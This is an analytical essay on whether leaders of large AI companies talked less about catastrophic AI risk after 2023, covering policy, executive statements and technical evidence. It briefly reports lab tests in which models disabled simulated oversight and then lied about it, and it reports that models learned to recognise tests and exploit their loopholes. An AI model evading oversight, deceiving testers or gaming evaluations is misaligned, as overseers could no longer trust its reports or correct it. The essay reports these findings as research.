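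The close reading avoids some of these problems, since people could see what a company meant. But the researchers still sorted companies into the same six groups, sometimes inconsistently. They describe Google as a responsible AI advocate in one passage and an accelerationist in another. They count Intel as a safety advocate because it promoted secure hardware, which has little to do with catastrophe. They also say Amazon regarded open models as a vulnerability, but the passage they quote is about using AI for cyber defence.

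More importantly, the study doesn't mention Google's request for CBRN and cyber testing or its reference to AGI, so a reader who relied on the study would think Google had said nothing about catastrophic danger. The study's conclusion holds if safety advocacy means asking for enforceable rules, which is roughly how it describes the term. But the conclusion is too strong if it is taken to mean that every company except Anthropic ignored the worst risks. The Institute for Progress's finding that frontier developers tended to avoid evidence of risks has the same problem, because it describes the group and may not fit each company.

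### What the companies got

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. House Science Committee (2026) says that the plan incorporated the public's comments and describes its three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump had ordered the plan in January with dominance as its stated goal, and the companies knew what kind of request would be welcome. Where the plan matches a company's request, the company may only have asked for something the administration already wanted to do, so a match does not by itself show that lobbying worked.

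The companies got most of what they had requested on infrastructure, including faster permits for data centres and power projects. Amazon welcomed the plan and again put energy and data centres first. IAPP's *AI in every home*, which compared 755 comments with the plan, also found that the White House had taken up the many calls for AI education. Google and Amazon had both asked for help retraining workers.

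Google got less of what it asked for on legal issues. The plan did not mention fair use or shield developers from liability for misuse. It did tell the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, to review investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation", and to reconsider some of its existing orders. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) described Microsoft as a likely winner.

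The administration also gave Google only part of what it wanted on state laws. The plan proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome rules, but a strategy document cannot override state law. In March 2026 the White House was still asking Congress to do so, in a four-page framework that Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls thin on details. On exports, the plan sought both to sell more American AI to friendly countries and to enforce chip controls more tightly, which gave Google and Anthropic each something they had asked for.

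The plan included more on catastrophic risk than Vance's Paris speech might have suggested. It kept the AI Safety Institute under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the administration's support for CAISI's work on testing frontier models for national security threats. It also praised the plan's backing for research on interpretability (how models arrive at their answers) and on ways to control AI systems. Research on control is at least related to the danger that Google had left out of its reply.

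Like Google, the White House kept the dangers that concern security agencies and dropped or played down many of the others. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. It also wanted CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

The AI Action Plan's firmest measure against a catastrophe was a proposed rule that institutions with federal research funding must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The plan called for enforcing this rule rather than relying on voluntary promises. The rule could stop someone from turning a model's advice into a real pathogen, even if the model's own safeguards had failed. But it would place the burden on laboratories and DNA suppliers. The plan included no equivalent duty for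 AI developers, nor the mandatory testing that Anthropic had proposed.

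## Did warnings of catastrophe disappear from these companies?

Warnings of catastrophe continued, though mostly from people who ran AI laboratories. Google's reply to the White House left out loss of control, but Demis Hassabis kept raising it in interviews throughout 2025, and in July 2026 he proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. At Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman wanted to limit the autonomy of the company's most powerful AI.

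### Hassabis and the other Google signers

Hassabis was in Paris for the February 2025 summit where Pichai said the biggest risk could be missing out. In an interview that week for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said AI gets harder to keep safe as its development becomes more of a race. He thought rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, and he was not hopeful, saying "Just look at climate."

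He gave a fuller account of the dangers that spring, when Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked him for the worst case. His two main worries were misuse, by anyone from individuals to "rogue nations", and "AGI risk itself", meaning the difficulty of staying in charge of autonomous systems that can improve themselves. He saw "significant risk" but did not say that disaster was likely. He thought that nobody could yet quantify the risk, because leading researchers disagreed, and that there was some evidence that control might be easier than the worst pessimists had expected.

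In the same interview, Hassabis defended Google's decision to drop its weapons pledge. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he had obtained a promise that it would not use the laboratory's technology for military purposes. He now said that the world had become much more dangerous and that people could no longer assume democratic values would win. He discussed both international rivalry and losing control of AI in the interview, so leaders who start talking about rivalry have not necessarily stopped warning about loss of control.

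There is less evidence about his colleagues. In April 2025 DeepMind researchers warned in a long safety paper of threats that could "permanently destroy humanity", according to Nolan (2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*). Shane Legg told Axios that month that AI was very powerful and that governments could and should regulate it. The Decoder reports that he thinks a "minimal AGI" is possible as early as 2028. The best evidence on James Manyika is the February 2025 blog post he wrote with Hassabis.

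Hassabis became more insistent over the following year. In June 2025 he told CNN that he worried more about misuse and weak controls on autonomous AI than about jobs, according to ABC 17 News. In December he warned of "catastrophic outcomes" such as cyberattacks on energy and water systems, and said such attacks were "probably almost already happening now" (Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025)). He put AGI five to ten years away. By May 2026 he expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 possible. He told Axios that safety work "needs to be accelerated" (*DeepMind CEO* (2026)).

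He was also increasingly open to slowing AI down. In January 2026 he told Semafor that it "may be a good thing" if component shortages held AI back (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). At Davos that month, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies would join, and he replied, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). But when the BBC asked him in February whether he could slow AI down, he said his firm was "only one player in the ecosystem" (The Daily Ittefaq, 2026). In 2023, Pichai had given much the same reason for not pausing.

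In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* described how such a condition might come about. It called for the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Laboratories would at first voluntarily share their frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, and signs of deception or attempts by a model to get round its safeguards. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

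This is much more specific than the sentence Hassabis signed in 2023, and it strongly suggests that he still did not think AI was safe.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Suleyman had signed the extinction statement before he joined Microsoft, so his later warnings show he was consistent, not that the company had become more worried. On 6 November 2025, he announced a Microsoft team that would build AI far more capable than people while keeping it under human control (Suleyman, 2025, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*).

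He asked how anyone would contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He described alignment as making the system "care" enough about humans not to harm them. Because such a system would keep changing, every company and government building one would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity". He wrote that he had met nobody with "a reassuring answer" about how to guarantee safety.

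Suleyman proposed that Microsoft focus on particular problems and restrict the AI's autonomy rather than build an unlimited system. He hoped this would make the AI easier to control. His best example was a medical system that solved 85% of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases, compared with about 20% for human doctors. A system could be superhuman at diagnosis without being able to do much else. But he also wanted to give everyone an AI companion that would help them learn, act and get things done, which is a much broader job. He did not explain what would keep the companion within safe limits.

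Suleyman was less reassuring than Brad Smith had been in 2023, because he said nobody yet knew how to guarantee control of a superintelligence. But he was vaguer about policy. He welcomed oversight in general and called for companies and governments to coordinate, but did not revive Microsoft's licensing plan or propose any other law.

His essay also had a commercial purpose. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, explain that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had limited what Suleyman could do. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took the announcement as a sign that Microsoft wanted to catch up in the race to AGI, though Suleyman had written that he rejected "narratives about a race to AGI". He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025,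 *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). He may well have believed this, but caution is also a good way for a late entrant to stand out from its rivals.

Suleyman presented his caution as company policy. In a Bloomberg interview that December, reproduced by Movistar Plus+ (2025), he said "That is our position" and attributed Microsoft's reputation with large businesses to its caution. His statements don't show what Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's two signers in 2023, were saying, and his prominence doesn't mean they had stopped talking about the risk.

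### Pichai on the probability of doom

In June 2025, four months after Pichai's Paris speech, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy human civilisation. Fridman put his own at about 10%. Pichai gave no number, but said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" and that he had a lot of faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*).

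He reasoned that an organisation can achieve almost anything if everyone in it works towards the same goal. Uniting all of humanity is much harder, but in his view a high enough risk of extinction would do it, and people would then reduce the risk. He called this "self-modulating". He therefore seems to have used "underlying risk" to mean the danger before people respond to it, which makes his remark less alarming than it sounds on its own.

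Pichai's argument works only if people recognise the danger while they can still act, and rivals then cooperate. Hassabis had told Axios in February that the world's record on climate change "doesn't bode well" for cooperation on AI. Pichai was also counting on people to worry, which he had discouraged in Paris. If everyone took that advice, their response would probably come later.

Pichai's answer to Fridman is closer to his 2023 interviews with CBS and *Hard Fork* than to his Paris speech. In all three interviews, the interviewer raised the subject of extreme risk. His prepared speeches left it out, so what he said about it depended more on the occasion than on the year.

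Pichai came close to explaining this himself in May 2026. In Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), an interviewer pointed out that Hassabis had used the term AGI in Google's annual developer keynote and Pichai had not. Pichai said he was sure the technology was moving towards AGI, but because he ran one of the world's largest companies, "the language I choose to use might be different than other people". He was talking about AGI, but his job probably also affects how he discusses catastrophe.

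### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, found the same division in its 2025 AI safety index. It concluded that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, but that Google's leaders do not, and that the company's official communications rarely mention these risks.

The institute based this conclusion on quotations from executives, links to news reports and company posts, and the names of people who had signed the extinction statement. It summarised each company's record in a few sentences. It gave no count of statements and no rule for choosing quotations, so this is a judgement based on examples, not a measurement of how often anyone spoke about risk.

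The examples make Google and DeepMind look more different than they were. The institute quoted Hassabis several times but Pichai only once, about missing out, and omitted Pichai's answer to Fridman. Its list of signers includes the three from DeepMind but not the two who signed as Google executives. It also dated one of Hassabis's warnings to 2024, although the article it linked to appeared in October 2023. The wrong date makes a warning from the height of the extinction debate look like evidence that he was still warning in 2024.

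The institute also campaigns on the issue. It organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and in October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A group with those aims may treat frequent talk of catastrophe as a sign of responsibility, but a company could say little and still test its models carefully. Even so, the institute's main conclusion about Google fits the interviews and speeches fairly well. Pichai could acknowledge extreme risk when asked, but he did not discuss it regularly.

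The index does not rate Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia. There is especially little evidence of what Amazon's leaders think. Amazon's February 2025 safety framework discussed catastrophic misuse in some detail, but it is a company document and does not show whether Andy Jassy is worried about the danger.

### Did beliefs change, or only the speakers?

Hassabis and Pichai attended several of the same events, which makes it possible to compare them without comparing different years.

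| Event | Hassabis | Pichai |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Told Axios that a race makes AI harder to keep safe | Said in a speech that the biggest risk could be missing out |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Told the BBC that research into AI's threats was urgent, and named misuse and loss of control | Gave a speech that mentioned neither danger |
| Google's developer conference, May 2026 | Said on stage that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity" | Did not use the term AGI in the keynote |

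The first two comparisons are not quite fair, because Hassabis was answering reporters and Pichai was giving a speech. Hassabis also said in New Delhi that the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks" (Malay Mail, 2026). Pichai might have said something similar if the BBC had asked him the same questions.

Format does not explain everything, though. Hassabis wrote about danger in his July essay without being asked. He also told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" words at the developer conference to make governments and the public prepare. Pichai spoke from the same stage but gave no similar warning. In April 2026, Pichai told *60 Minutes* that "America must take the lead" in AI (Business Today's *Sundar Pichai’s AI warning* (2026)).

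None of this suggests that Hassabis or Suleyman had stopped believing in catastrophic risk. Pichai's beliefs are harder to judge, but his answer to Fridman suggests he probably had not come to see the danger as negligible. The change is clearer in the subjects he chose to raise himself.

### One company with two messages

It is fairly normal for the head of a laboratory and the head of a large company to talk about different things. Hassabis knows the research and gets questions about where it might lead. Pichai is also responsible for search, advertising and cloud computing, and at the New Delhi summit he defended Google's spending on AI against fears of a bubble (Nolan, 2026, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense*). If every executive had to use the same language, the company's lawyers and lobbyists would probably choose it, and Hassabis would be less free to warn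 anyone.

Pichai's position was less urgent than Hassabis's but did not contradict it. He told *Hard Fork* that the two had discussed the singularity remark many times, and that people building AGI ought to tell the public if they think it is close. He also said that laboratories should consult widely before AI begins to improve itself rapidly, and that they must avoid racing at that stage.

The arrangement is harder to defend when the two messages imply different policies. In a March 2025 filing, Google told the White House that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. Sixteen months later, Hassabis proposed mandatory tests before release and a body that could slow development. Hassabis could reassure a senator worried about AI, while Google's lobbyists could still cite the filing to oppose a bill that would enact his proposals.

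DeepMind's position within Google makes it difficult to treat Hassabis as an independent scientist. Semafor notes that the lab was once largely autonomous but is now central to Google's products. Hassabis told Semafor that his closing line at the developer conference was deliberate and that "we debated it back and forth". He did not say who "we" were, but if they included Google's management, the company had approved the event's most dramatic sentence.

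Google may simply have changed its mind between March 2025 and July 2026, as models became more capable. In May 2026 Pichai called the White House's plans for an executive order on AI oversight "a prudent approach", though he had not yet seen the details. But Hassabis's proposal did not clearly commit the company. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes it as a "personal manifesto". He published it on his own Substack but signed it as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Google could benefit from his reputation for caution without promising to support the rules he proposed.

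## Did technical evidence from 2023 to 2025 justify less concern?

The leaders of the four companies would have had a good reason to talk less about catastrophe if research after 2023 had shown that the danger was smaller or further off than people had thought. Evidence that a particular policy would not reduce the danger would have been a reason to drop the policy, but not to worry less. Microsoft could have given up on licensing for that reason alone.

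Most of the reassuring evidence appeared before the Paris summit in February 2025, and most of the worrying evidence came afterwards. Nobody at the summit could have relied on results that came out in March, for example.

### Two early experiments on biological attacks

In January 2024, OpenAI and the research institute RAND each published an experiment on whether a chatbot would help someone plan a biological attack. Both compared people with a chatbot and the internet to people with only the internet, because a chatbot adds little danger if it only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine.

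In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, RAND researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams of three people play attackers. Twelve of the teams took part in the main comparison, which covered four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others could also use one of two chatbots. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Eight experts in biology or security then scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

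On average, the teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than the teams without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64); chance alone would often produce one at least as large. None of the plans was good enough to work. One of the chatbots refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. The researchers concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not plan such an attack.

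The comparison included only twelve teams, so it could have missed a fair amount of help from the chatbots. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Who was on a team seemed to matter more. An extra team, whose members knew a lot about chatbots but had no background in biology, got the highest score of all 15, although fewer experts scored its plan. The researchers attributed its success mainly to diligent reading of scientific papers.

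OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. OpenAI randomly gave some members of each group access to GPT-4, and the biologists got a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks that covered the stages of an attack. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift".

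OpenAI admitted that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. The trial also tested whether people could find information, which is much easier than doing the laboratory work. That March, Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either experiment as conclusive, and thought both were more useful as guides to future research.

Both studies support the claim that the danger from 2023's models was small. They provide little evidence about later models, and both research teams expected the technology to improve. By the Paris summit, the results were a year old. OpenAI had already raised its rating of biological and other CBRN risk from low to medium when it released its o1 models in September 2024.

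### Was progress slowing down?

A better argument for less urgency came in late 2024, when several news organisations reported that larger models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own laboratory, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up a model's initial training had levelled off. If progress in AI as a whole had also levelled off, AGI might be further away than it had seemed in 2023.

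Pichai partly agreed. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, he said that progress would get harder in 2025 because "the low-hanging fruit is gone". This is the clearest case of a chief executive from the four companies describing technical evidence that might have justified less urgency. But he was discussing Google's products and competitors, and drew no conclusion about danger. Huang, who had always been less worried than Pichai, told investors in November 2024 that scaling was still working, so he can't have based his optimism on a slowdown.

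Any slowdown affected only the gains from initial training. Developers were already getting better results by training models further after that stage and letting them do more computing before they answered. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that these methods became more important during 2025, and that using more computing power for initial training still helped.

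By late 2026, the argument for less concern had become very weak. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's central estimate, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

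### What experts were saying before Paris

The first *International AI Safety Report* came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before Pichai's speech. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio led the work. It was mildly reassuring about loss of control, since it reported broad agreement that current AI could not escape human control. But experts disagreed about whether future systems would be able to.

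The report was less reassuring about biological weapons. It stated that new models could write technical instructions for producing pathogens and toxins that were better than plans written by experts with PhDs, though it was unclear how much this would help a novice. People in Paris could have read this recent summary of the evidence, which gave no strong reason to think the danger had shrunk since 2023.

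Researchers had also begun to publish evidence of deception, with the best-known early results appearing in December 2024. In laboratory tests, some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. The behaviour was fairly simple and the situations were artificial, so the tests were not evidence that chatbots on sale were plotting against their users. But they weakened a common reason for optimism, that models usually did what people asked, because good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if a model can mislead the people testing it.

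In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often told tests apart from real use and found loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability might go undetected before release. They still judged that current systems could not cause a serious loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

### How long a task can AI complete?

In March 2025, a month after the summit, METR published what became the most widely discussed measurement of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) rated models by the length of the tasks they could complete, defined as the time a skilled person took to do the same tasks. The aim was to express a model's ability in units that people could understand.

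They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine-learning research. The shortest took a person about a second, and the longest took 30 hours. Professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers estimated the times for some tasks that had no reliable human result. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a curve for each model using this formula:

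probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here, t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half. So h is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, which METR calls the model's 50% time horizon.

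The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, from that year, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, which the researchers added in a later revision, reached about 110 minutes. The horizon for tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was only about a fifth as long. Models also did worse on messier tasks, where they had to look for information or got no clear feedback.

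Later models have surpassed the 110-minute result. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 recent models could complete tasks that took a person about a working week, and that the length was doubling every 3.6 months. If that length had kept doubling every seven months after o3, it would not have reached 40 hours until late 2027.

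METR changed its set of tasks, partly because it had to. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended work, and the models did badly on some of it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the new, model-designed AI tests useful.

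Other researchers have checked the chart and mostly confirmed the rapid growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Individual models' horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's data to estimate how difficult each task was for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so much of the growth in the two years after its 2023 release was in the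 range where difficulty hardly rose. This partly supports people who were unimpressed by progress in that period, though Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the overall exponential growth.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence that benchmark results exaggerate how much work AI can take over, but weaker evidence about hacking, where an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

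### Developers start taking precautions

In 2025 three leading developers stopped treating AI help with biological weapons as a problem only for future models. Anthropic was the first, in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. It did so because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, although its tests had not shown this conclusively.

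OpenAI warned in June 2025 that some successors to o3 would probably reach its high-risk level for biology, according to Fortune (2025). The following month it gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* explains that OpenAI thought the system might meaningfully help a novice cause biological harm. OpenAI described its decision as precautionary.

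In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think became the first Google DeepMind model to trigger an early alert for chemical and biological risk under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, and the company added further protections. An early alert means that a model is getting close to the level Google considers critical, but does not prove that the model has reached it.

Bengio and colleagues describe all three decisions and some of the changes in the evidence since the RAND and OpenAI experiments. In one newer trial, models without the usual safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Another study found that o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. But the effect on actual risk remained uncertain, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

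Some researchers think the danger had arrived even earlier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, questioned three models from 2024 and concluded that they could already guide a motivated user. RAND published the paper almost two years after its own first study had found no measurable effect. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Brent and McKelvey used newer models and judged whether the answers were accurate, but did not compare users with people who had only the internet. They showed that the models could give accurate answers, but not that an attacker would do better with the models than with the internet alone.

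These findings were also relevant to Microsoft, which sold access to OpenAI's models, and Amazon, which sold access to Anthropic's. By the summer of 2025, three of the four companies were selling models whose makers had taken extra precautions against biological misuse.

The table compares the evidence available on the day of Pichai's Paris speech with the most recent evidence as of late 2026.

| Measure | 10 February 2025 | Late 2026 |
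|---|---|---|
| Help with biological attacks | Two inconclusive trials of 2023 models, and growing worry about newer ones | Extra safeguards at three developers since 2025, but mixed evidence of practical help in February 2026 |
| Length of software tasks | METR's trend not yet published | About a working week, with much weaker results on tasks that need judgement |
| Deception in tests | First prominent results two months old | Models recognise tests more often |
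| Pace of progress | Reports of smaller gains from larger models | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, on METR's estimate |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | None | None |

### Evidence against particular policies

The research did give executives some reason to doubt the policies they had discussed in 2023 and 2024. California's SB 1047 identified dangerous models mainly by the computing power used to train them. As developers found other ways to improve their models, computing power became a less reliable sign of capability. A model below the bill's threshold might be more capable than one above it.

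Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. A law aimed at the most expensive general-purpose models would miss nearly all of these tools. Newsom had made a similar point in his veto message.

Testing before release, which Microsoft had wanted to make a condition of its proposed licences, also looked less dependable once models could recognise a test. However, a government that knows its tests can miss a dangerous capability has a reason to improve them or to require other protections as well. These findings can justify opposing a particular bill, but they do not reduce the danger, and models' ability to recognise tests probably increases it.

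### Did the executives cite any of this?

The leaders rarely cited technical evidence. Smith's essay of January 2025 contained no test results, and neither did Google's reply to the White House that March. In Paris, Pichai did not mention the experiments on biological attacks, the most useful evidence he could have cited.

That month, Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he would take claims about AGI more seriously if the world economy was growing by 10% a year. That is a sensible test of whether AI has transformed the economy, but a poor way to detect the risk of a biological attack, which could happen without such growth.

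The main exception was Hassabis, who said in the spring of 2025 that there was some evidence AI might be easier to control than pessimists had expected. His warnings still became more urgent over the following year, which was roughly the right response to what developers reported in 2025.

Pichai's speeches did not change in the same way. By February 2026 Google's own model had set off a warning about chemical and biological risk, but his New Delhi speech that month did not mention such dangers. The company probably had not missed the research. Google DeepMind and Microsoft both reviewed the second *International AI Safety Report*, published the same month, which lists James Manyika as an informal reviewer.

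Executives don't always explain their reasons in public, and their scientists may have reassured them in private, so the lack of citations only weakly suggests that they had no technical evidence in mind. But if test results had driven the change, company scientists should have become less worried before the chief executives did. Hassabis, the scientist with the fullest public record, became more worried.

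### Two years without a disaster

The best defence of the new tone is the record of public use, which does not depend on any of these studies. By early 2025 hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots, in some cases for more than two years, and none had used one to cause mass deaths. In July 2024 Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable models of its time. Anyone could download it and remove its safeguards, and Meta could not take it back, but no catastrophe followed. People who had expected a catastrophe soon were wrong, and it was reasonable to trust their other predictions less.

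Two years without a catastrophe should count heavily against the most alarming short-term forecasts. Suppose someone in 2023 thought chatbots were equally likely to carry a 50% chance of catastrophe each year or almost none. If the alarming view were right, two years without a catastrophe would have had only a 25% probability, so that person should lower their belief in it from 50% to about 20%.

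Most warnings were much less extreme, and a quiet period is very weak evidence against them. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that recorded only 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, out of more than 209,000 attacks of all kinds. Most of the 36 killed nobody. That rate implies one or two attempts every two years. If AI had raised the chance of an attempt becoming a catastrophe from 1% to 10%, the probability of two years without a catastrophe would fall only from about 99% to 87%. Someone who had thought the 1% and 10% figures equally likely should, after two such years, still give the 10% figure a 47% chance of being right.

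The rarity of attacks also supports the optimists' view to some extent. If Brent and McKelvey are right that Llama 3.1 and other 2024 models could guide an attacker, the knowledge had been available for some time without anyone managing to use it. Perhaps very few people want to carry out such an attack, or most of those who do can't complete the laboratory work. Either would be a good reason to think the danger was smaller than the models' answers suggest. But attacks would then be rare because few people are both willing and able to carry them out, and a single determined and competent group could suddenly change that.

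The lack of disasters so far is weakest as evidence against loss of control. The people who signed the extinction statement mostly feared systems that did not exist yet. GPT-4 could manage software tasks of about four minutes, so its failure to escape human control is almost no evidence about a model that can work for a week. Extinction would also leave no one to record it, so anyone who checks the record will find that it has not happened, whatever the risk was.

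A dangerous technology usually produces some near misses before a catastrophe, so a more careful optimist could point to the absence of smaller accidents. That argument was stronger in February 2025 than it is now. During 2025 AI companies increasingly reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using their models in cyberattacks, and in mid-2026 AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests.

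When OpenAI explained its approach to biological risk in 2025, it said it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. None of the four companies' chief executives seems to have explicitly defended a wait-and-see approach. Pichai came closest in Paris, when he argued that each generation worries needlessly about new technology.

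## How did the second Trump administration affect what executives said?

The change of government may explain why the companies' leaders talked less about catastrophe, if new evidence does not. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Since October 2023, that order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that California's SB 1047 later used too.

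Three days later Trump signed an order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It made American dominance in AI the official goal and required agencies to find and undo anything from Biden's order that conflicted with that goal. It also gave officials 180 days to write what became the AI Action Plan. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

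The administration also wanted to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against a compromise she had negotiated.

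Trump tried again to curb state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state's legislation, so California's SB 53 remained law.

The Senate vote showed that Washington was divided on AI. Almost three months later, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had written the 2023 licensing framework, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to submit them for federal testing before release. A company that still wanted binding safety rules had allies in both parties. The pressure to stop asking for such rules came mainly from the White House and some senior Republicans in Congress.

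### Gifts, investments and praise

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia each gave or pledged $1 million for Trump's second inauguration, an early show of goodwill. Microsoft's contribution was double the $500,000 it had given to both Biden's inauguration and Trump's first. Sundar Pichai and Jeff Bezos sat near Trump at the ceremony, while Jensen Huang was travelling in Asia.

Companies also publicised their big investments. In April 2025 Nvidia said that it and its partners would produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years, and the White House took credit. But companies would probably have spent much of the money whoever was president. The $80 billion that Microsoft advertised in January was for a financial year that had begun the previous July, under Biden. Amazon promoted a $20 billion investment in Pennsylvania in its statement welcoming the AI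 Action Plan, but also mentioned that it had spent more than $156 billion on data centres and supply chains since 2011.

The day after the plan came out, the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan*, a page of praise that began with a quote from Huang: "America's unique advantage that no country could possibly have is President Trump." He had said this at an AI event in Washington, nine days after Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume selling one of its chips in China.

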